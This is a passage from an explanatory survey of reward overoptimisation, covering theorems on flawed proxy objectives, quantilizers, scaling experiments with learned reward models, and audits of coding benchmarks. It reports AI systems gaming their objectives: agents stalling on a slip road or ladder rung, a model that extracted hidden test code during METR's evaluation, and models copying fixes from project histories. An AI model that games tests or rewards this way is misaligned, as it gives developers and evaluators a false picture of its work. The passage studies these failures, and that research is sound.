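Light tails ought to be good news, yet experiments had already found true quality falling as search against a reward model intensified. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of true value, and they give an example of how much this matters. Suppose rotas within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the computer scores all other rotas perfectly. A score above 10 then almost certainly belongs to a middling rota with a huge error, because a rota that really deserves a 10 is far rarer. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but as the threshold rises, expected true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better middling rotas need less luck to pass, so the accepted ones cluster near 1.)

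### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also accurately capture some of the things people care about and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of attributes and assume that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. A machine keeps changing the world to raise its score, which depends on only some of the attributes.

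Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four amounts. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 and the other two at 6, for a total of 18, and the owners tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement.

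The machine first uses the spare resources, which raises the total to about 19.5. It then has to take resources from diversity and well-being. If it takes equally from both, the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and then declines. If no attribute can go below zero, the machine stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1.

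The same reasoning applies to any objective that omits some attributes. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it and spend the resources on attributes the objective mentions. If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. With unlimited resources, the machine could raise its score without lowering the unmentioned attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Any change, pushed far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less benefit for the resources it uses and some further technical assumptions are met. A different search method wouldn't help, because the proof's only assumption about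 the search is that the machine eventually reaches the highest score it can or raises its score without limit.

They suggest two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the attributes missing from its objective as they are, so that it can't make gains by reducing them. The other is to keep changing the objective so that it always includes the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. In the website example, this would mean favouring revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5. The remedies can be combined in an objective that trades the attribute where resources currently do the least good for the one where they do the most, and leaves the others alone. This leads to the best possible state. However, people have to change the objective before the machine has changed the world very much, and a faster machine would leave them less time to do so.

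### Whether a narrow objective does harm depends on the starting point

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions. In one example, the attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True value is x + y, but the objective includes only happiness. Maximising it leads to a world with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The resulting true value of 4.25 is a fall from 6 if the world started with 3 units of each attribute, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

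The condition about changes in every direction holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Neth also objects that it excludes any account of value that limits how bad things can get, even though a narrow objective can do harm under those accounts too. The proposed replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, but not if it starts with 2 of each.

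A narrow objective is therefore most dangerous where there is already a lot to lose. Neth's results concern only the long run, so they don't show how much search it takes before the harm begins. As for remedies, Neth doubts that people could keep choosing the right attributes, since they use proxies precisely because they can't measure everything. A less demanding plan is to run the machine until things seem to be getting worse, switch it off, and write a better objective. That requires people to notice the decline in time and still be able to switch the machine off.

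Neth also points out that the model covers only "subset proxies", which leave attributes out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights, or to one that relies on something merely correlated with what people want. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying.

### Disastrous objectives that pass a test

Cross and colleagues provide one, along with two theorems about a more general worry. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. They ask whether an agent with disastrous values could pass the test.

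They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting probability for every state of the world, a target that scores the states, and a number k for search power. The rule must have four properties:

- At k = 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
- Raising k never lowers the expected score.
- As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.
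- As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the maximum.

The last two properties are equivalent if the scores have upper and lower limits, as they do in all the paper's results. The definition covers many kinds of search, including one that jumps straight to the best state. It also covers the Boltzmann optimiser, which reweights the states by a factor of e^(k × score), as in Goldilocks' Law.

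Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting point, drives expected true value to the worst possible level as k grows. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected true value ends at or below a chosen level.

Their railway example shows how this can happen. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls one switch for each train. People want both trains to go straight on. Sending one train round a turn wastes time, and sending both round a turn makes them crash. The agent's values match people's values, except that it scores the crash highest.

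| State | True value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each of the four states starts with a probability of 25%. At k = 10, the Boltzmann formula gives the crash a weight of e^10 and the best state a weight of e^9, so the crash is about 2.7 times as likely. After rescaling, the probabilities are 25.9% for both trains going straight, 3.5% and 0.2% for the two single turns, and 70.4% for the crash. The expected true value is 0.9 × 0.259 + 0.7 × 0.035 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 0.26.

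| Search power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true value | Expected true value with the correct objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, and its search is equally strong in the last two columns. More search improves the result when the objective is correct and worsens it when the objective is flawed.

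The first theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states, where the test limits the share of states on which the agent and people disagree. If people consider no state perfect, one disagreement is enough for a catastrophe, because the agent could give the worst state the highest score, so the test would have to rule out every disagreement. A world of 20 on/off switches has about a million states, so even an agent that was right about 99.9999% of them could be catastrophic. The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. For example, if 100 states are perfect and people's values distinguish at least three levels, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about at least 101 states, because it must also underrate all the perfect ones.

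This test is rather crude because it counts every state equally, whereas a railway engineer would check the crash first. The second theorem covers more flexible tests, in a world described by numbers that vary continuously, such as the positions of atoms. The researchers can choose how often to sample each region, and the agent passes if it rarely disagrees with people by more than some tolerance. However small the researchers make the tolerance and the permitted rate of disagreement, some catastrophic agent passes. To construct one, Cross and colleagues take the true values and add a narrow spike at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. They can always make the spike narrow enough for the agent to pass.

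A narrower spike is also harder for a search to find. Suppose the spike outscores everything else on a billionth of the space. A test of a million random states would miss it 99.9% of the time, but a blind search through a billion states would hit it about 63% of the time. Faster search can therefore select a faulty outcome that a reasonable test missed, unless testing becomes more thorough at the same rate. Checking the worst state directly would rule out a total catastrophe, but a spike right beside it could still lead to an outcome nearly as bad.

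The third theorem covers Neth's point about weights. People and the agent care about the same complete list of attributes but may trade them off differently. If the attributes have limits, the agent will at least move towards the Pareto frontier, where raising any attribute means lowering another. A partially catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some point on that frontier has low enough true value. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

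The size of the mistake in an agent's weights matters a great deal. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, the best total is 6.64. An agent that gives happiness twice its proper weight still reaches 6.47. One that gives happiness a hundred times its proper weight ends with no beauty and a total of 4.25. The theorem covers both agents, because it requires only that the agent want more of every attribute.

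Cross and colleagues stress that all three theorems show only that disastrous proxies exist. Training may be very unlikely to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people if the test is strict. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple values, but the estimate would then depend on the programming language used to define simplicity, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners. The theorems show that passing such a test doesn't guarantee that unlimited optimisation is safe, but they don't show whether systems that pass usually turn out well.

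### Rewarding the means as if they were ends

Some proxies are likely to be bad because they reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Designers often reward progress, and people who judge a machine's behaviour tend to approve of steps that lead to good outcomes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead to the worst possible result.

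In a version of their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state worth 0. At each step it has a 1% chance of moving to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can continue to the goal, which is worth 100, and then return to waiting. An agent that always continues to the goal averages about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Always going on now scores about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state forever scores 5. A search for the best policy will therefore lead the agent to stay there, where it loses 1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible average. Any reward above roughly 1 for the intermediate state, only 1% of the reward for the goal, has the same effect.

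The proxy fails because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a proxy mixes even a little expected future reward into the reward for each state, the agent does as badly as possible once the goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough. The theorem applies only to this three-state example, though they expect the same problem wherever both features are present.

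Learning the reward from people can cause this mistake. When people compare two short pieces of behaviour, they usually consider what will happen next, but a common learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each piece. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves in this way, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how much people value being in it. More comparisons wouldn't correct the mistake, because the proof assumes unlimited data. The learning method needs a better model of how people choose.

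The paper gives a real example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success and cured patients leave, the therapist scores best by repeating the first exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the therapist might then get stuck repeating another intermediate step.

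Rewarding progress isn't always a mistake. Marklund and colleagues note that researchers worked out in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. But the designer has to keep the reward for progress separate from the reward for the goal, and a reward model learned from people's choices may already have mixed the two.

### Choosing at random among the top options

Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard AI systems optimise, and they suggest quantilizers, which Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the rotas that competent managers would write. It then picks an action at random from the top 1%, say, as ranked by the proxy.

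A quantilizer that keeps only the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If one in 100,000 rotas from that distribution would be a disaster, the quantilizer picks a disaster at most one time in 1,000, even if the proxy gives every disastrous rota the highest score. More generally, if the proxy overrates actions by at most c on average in the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer keeps the top fraction f, the chosen action's expected overrating is at most c/f. This bound holds for heavy-tailed errors, missing attributes and narrow spikes.

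A quantilizer, by design, gives up most of what a stronger search could find. Picking from the top 1% takes about 6.6 bits of search power, and each further bit doubles the limit on the risk. If a brilliant plan makes up only a billionth of the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in ten million runs, however fast its computer is. This is a serious drawback for anyone who hoped that plan search would discover things no human planner would think of.

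People also have to supply the trusted distribution and estimate how common disasters are in it. Small risks add up over many decisions. At one disaster per 1,000 rotas, a hospital that draws up a rota every week has about a 5% chance of a disaster each year. Designers will also be tempted to keep a smaller fraction, because performance may seem to improve for a long time before something suddenly goes wrong. If a quantilizer helps design its successor, nothing in particular would lead it to design another quantilizer.

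## Experiments that increase optimisation against a learned reward

The theorems show that searching with an imperfect objective can do harm, but not how soon this happens with the reward models that developers train. Measuring this requires two scores for every answer, one from the proxy that guides the search and one from the people whose approval the proxy predicts. Human scores are expensive because people must compare many answers to detect small differences in quality.

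### A larger model in place of the judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model. Their "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. A language model wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of requests, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies, reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

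They then searched against each proxy using best-of-n, with up to 60,000 answers to choose from, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold model scored the results but did not influence the search.

One of the requests was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, "A sponge" got the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a muddled sentence about a tornado, which got 0.90 to the sponge's 0.23 but had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly as the search gets stronger, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

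### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measure the strength of the search by a distance, d, which is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model's answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is again log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, counted from zero at the starting model, fits these curves:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

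The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how quickly search raises the gold score at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles the best score that any amount of search can reach.

The table works this out for made-up constants. Both proxies have an α of 1, but the better one has half the β.

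| Answers drawn (n) | Distance d | True score, β = 0.2 | True score, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 | 2.47 |

Even with the worse proxy, drawing the first 1,000 answers improves the result considerably. But someone who already draws that many would get a worse result from a computer a thousand times faster if they used all its speed to draw more. At about 200 billion answers, the worse proxy's gain has disappeared, while the better proxy's gain is just reaching its peak of 2.5.

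Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which can't be right. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, this curve peaks at a d of about 4.5, or 20 nats, with a score of about 1.8.

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Divergence therefore can't show which of two methods has searched harder. Changes unrelated to the reward add to it, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

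In these experiments, the usual penalty on divergence acted like stopping the search early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A larger language model did not make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started from better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

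*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline in the true score and may have made it worse.

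### Why the true score falls

If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, more search would still raise the true score, so such errors can't explain a falling curve. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and a strong search will find answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

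This explanation is consistent with the light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues found, because the search can keep moving towards the kinds of answer the proxy overrates even if no single error is very large.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a more recent example, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the language model learned that apologising increased its reward, and it kept apologising until training collapsed. A larger search budget would only have helped it find this behaviour sooner.

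Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n does no harm at any n. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of search done after training, while the system is producing its reply. Depending on the proxy's errors, the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Someone who has seen only the first part of such a curve could easily misjudge the rest.

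### Spending more on the objective

The same experiments also contain the best evidence that computing power can help when it is used to enlarge the reward model. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the peak gold score changed predictably. Larger proxies withstood more search without any extra information from the judge. A developer with a fixed set of labels would therefore do better to use some of the computing budget for a larger reward model than for more draws.

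More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether extra training could replace extra data. They measured the loss on unseen comparisons, which is about 0.693 for a model that only guesses.

| Training | Loss on unseen comparisons |
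| --- | --- |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two rows used the same number of training steps. Training again on the old comparisons left the gold score after search unchanged, while training on new ones raised it substantially. Using computing power to train the objective therefore helps up to a point, but here it couldn't replace the judge's answers.

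In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much extra comparisons help with newer models. Their gold judge has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

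That is very slow growth, and their theory gives a reason for it. Suppose the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The system learns from M comparisons and may move at most K nats from its starting model. A fraction p of all the answers is relevant to any one prompt. The expected gain is then at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

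M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the quality of the rest. The system can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average. This limit applies to every method of training the proxy, because the argument doesn't depend on how the system uses the comparisons.

If σ and p are both 1, the limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Doubling the limit of 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 13 nats, which corresponds to the best of roughly 1.6 million answers. Further search gains nothing and may make the result worse. In this model, the best n therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

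Like the lower bound by Marklund and colleagues, the theory assumes that one answer's score gives no information about another's. Real reward models do generalise, or they would have been useless on the 128 new prompts, so the theory can't fully explain why the curve fits. The data also don't establish this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. Growth proportional to the number of comparisons explained only 57%, so it looks very unlikely that each new label helps as much as the last in this setting. Growth was also slow when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

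Developers can also collect new comparisons during the search. As the language model moves away from its starting point, people compare its latest answers, and the developer retrains the reward model on their judgements. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance and the constants don't change, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining adds βd log k to the gold score. In the earlier example with a peak of 1.8, a second round would raise the score to about 3.0. They didn't test this, and the formula must fail for large k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last. It also reports that evaluators with more capacity for reasoning aren't necessarily harder to exploit.

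### The gold judge is also a model

In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would surely prefer the sponge answer, but by the experiment's standard the stronger search had found a better one.

These experiments measure how far a proxy differs from a larger reward model, but they can't measure how far that larger model differs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this second gap a separate source of overoptimisation and consider its omission the main limitation of their work. People also make mistakes when they label answers. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, and the people watching approved. A larger reward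 model trained on such approval would predict it more accurately but still reward the hand for only appearing to grasp the ball.

The improvement from larger proxies is hard to generalise to human values because the gold model is a network of the same general design as the proxies. A big enough proxy with enough labels could in principle copy it almost exactly, but nobody knows whether a reward model can come that close to what people value, even with perfect labels. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy would agree with a gold model more than with a person. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

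The 2022 language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable systems might do so, and that the paper's curves might then no longer hold. The curves are therefore a poor guide to how much search would be safe with a much stronger system.

### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

A smooth curve gives some warning, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that this warning can be missing. They wrote nine flawed objectives by hand for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game *Riverraid*. They also wrote the true objective for each task, so they could calculate the true score exactly. They then trained agents of different sizes, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand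 times as big as the smallest.

With five of the nine objectives, the true score fell as agents got larger. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly when agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy.

The clearest case is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true objective includes keeping the average journey time short, but the agent is rewarded for a high average speed instead. Small agents learned to let their cars merge, which slightly slowed everyone else, so testing only these agents would not have revealed the flaw in the objective. Larger agents kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all eleven to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50. If the eleventh car never moves and the others drive at 60, the average rises to about 54.5, even though one driver never completes the journey.

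The proxy and true scores were positively correlated in most tasks, including several where larger agents did harm. A good correlation on the behaviour of weak agents therefore gives little reassurance about strong ones.

In the other four tasks, larger agents did no such harm. In one version of *Riverraid*, the objective rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true score was the game's own score. Larger agents flew better, shot less and survived longer, which also earned them more points, though some agents found a bug that let them hover at the start of the level. With another *Riverraid* objective, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, a larger network did no harm, but longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it.

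Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. These were small agents in simulators with deliberately flawed objectives, so the count of five in nine is not evidence of how often real objectives fail. The sudden changes matter more, because they mean a developer can't safely extrapolate from a series of good results.

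### Best-of-n with a built-in limit

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why best-of-n goes wrong and gives a version that avoids the problem. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on ordinary answers is ε. Among n answers, the squared errors add up to nε² on average. The winner's squared error can't be larger than that sum, so its typical error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 answers. For 10,000 answers it is 1, the full range of scores, so it no longer guarantees anything.

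When n is small, by contrast, the few answers sampled may not include an excellent one. The resulting shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A developer who uses best-of-n has to balance the two drawbacks with a single n, and the right n may differ from one prompt to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the damage does grow with √n, and that in some even the ideal n leaves a larger shortfall than necessary.

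Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, lets the amount of computing be set separately from the amount of trust in the reward model. It gives each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The answer's new probability is its old probability times its weight. The developer chooses β, a caution setting unrelated to the β in the overoptimisation curves. The program sets λ so that the new probabilities add up to one. To produce an answer, the program draws answers from the language model and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight.

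Suppose one answer in a million scores 1 and all the others score 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten million answers will almost certainly be the outlier. With β at 0.1, λ is about 0.4, so ordinary answers get a weight of 1 and the outlier gets 6. Its chance of selection rises from one in a million to six in a million and stays there, however many more answers the computer draws. This resembles the cap that a quantilizer imposes, and it has the same drawback if the outlier really is a brilliant answer.

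Huang and colleagues tested both methods on problems with known answers, so they could score each answer as right or wrong without a gold model. The table shows how much the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, changed when it could draw up to 8,192 answers per question. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths problems, and MATH is a harder set.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
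| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest reward model, the system did worse at primary-school maths when it drew thousands of extra answers than when it answered once. Pessimism removed that loss. Many of the other differences between the methods are within the margin of error, and the pessimistic results use the best caution setting for each case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Changing the reward model mattered far more. With Llama-RM, plain best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic version, and on MATH it did much better than with the larger Armo-RM, so the reward model's suitability mattered more here than its size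 or a safer search.

### Training against flawed checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also uses exact true scores, in a study of a language model that has to cite the right material in its explanations. An exact checker can score every explanation, but the model trains for 150 steps against checkers with deliberate gaps. When it trained against one of these, the flawed checker's score reached 0.940 on 96 test cases, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the exact score fell to 0.639. The explanations cited more and more items without getting longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

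Three kinds of gap caused problems and a fourth did no harm. The paper also reports that simply asking models for such explanations gives a precision of about 0.50 to 0.54, whether the model has 14 billion parameters or is among the most advanced available. It concludes that the objective, rather than the model's capacity, limits the quality of the explanations. This directly supports the usual reply to hopes for faster search, but only for one narrow task whose true score a program can compute.

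Search over prompts can go wrong in the same way, even without training. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an automatic search rewrote a system's instructions, and one change raised the measured agreement between the system's reasons and the reference reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had started copying the reference wording, and it was no more precise at finding defects than before.

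Problems can also appear while the true score is rising. *CriticHack* (2026) trains simulated robots on rewards from models that watch them, and reads the actual outcome from the simulator. Task success rose during training, but so did one kind of failure, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

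## How stronger AI systems have treated flawed objectives in practice

Gao and colleagues kept a reward model fixed while they searched against it harder and harder. Observations of the most advanced AI systems lack that control, because a new model usually differs from the last in its data, training and tools as well as its ability. A change in how often it cheats can therefore have several causes. But these systems do exploit accidental flaws in objectives that developers actually use.

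### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, tried in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how the testers scored attempts in which the model cheated.

| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
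| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

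Suppose a model attempts a two-day task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the four attempts with cheating, the rate is three in six, or 50%. Depending on how the testers treat cheating, the same ten attempts therefore put the task beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly on it.

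METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest assumes that the model couldn't do any task on which it cheated, and it depends on how well the testers detect cheating. The highest is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. The third excludes attempts in which the model cheated, which removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been among the most informative. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, the testers believe that the model is not much more capable than its rivals.

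GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case because it had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The wording of the tasks and prompts may have contributed to that rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model's time horizon of 11.3 hours is about level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. This scoring method lowers the time horizon of any model that cheats, so the comparison doesn't show that weaker models cheat more.

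### Programming tests that reject correct programs

It should be relatively easy to write objectives for ordinary programming, since a computer can run and test a finished program. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes its problems from real bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. A model is given the description and the old code, and its change has to pass tests that it can't see. Some tests check that the change fixes the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each, and keeping 500.

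Many of the 500 were still faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so it rejected correct programs that used another name or had no such function.
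- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are especially likely to be faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but it did not check 362 of the 500.

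Having seen the answer helps a model pass a test that demands an unstated name, while more skill at programming doesn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed it knew about this parameter from the project's release notes. Every advanced model in the audit could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Rising scores therefore partly reflected how much of the benchmark the models had seen in training.

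OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew this advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated those, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249. These counts are 27% and 34% of the public set, and they exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

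Some of the faults let bad programs pass. The engineers named tests that check too little of the requested feature as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. An incomplete repair can pass such a test, so a stronger search may raise the score without producing a better program.

Models also found answers that were accessible during the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a test by the programming tool maker Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from a project's history or the web in 63% of its successful attempts. After Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access,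 the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems whose fixes it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It apparently could have solved most of them without looking, but it received full credit either way. Since a model may cheat on problems it could have solved, scoring every cheat as a failure may also understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

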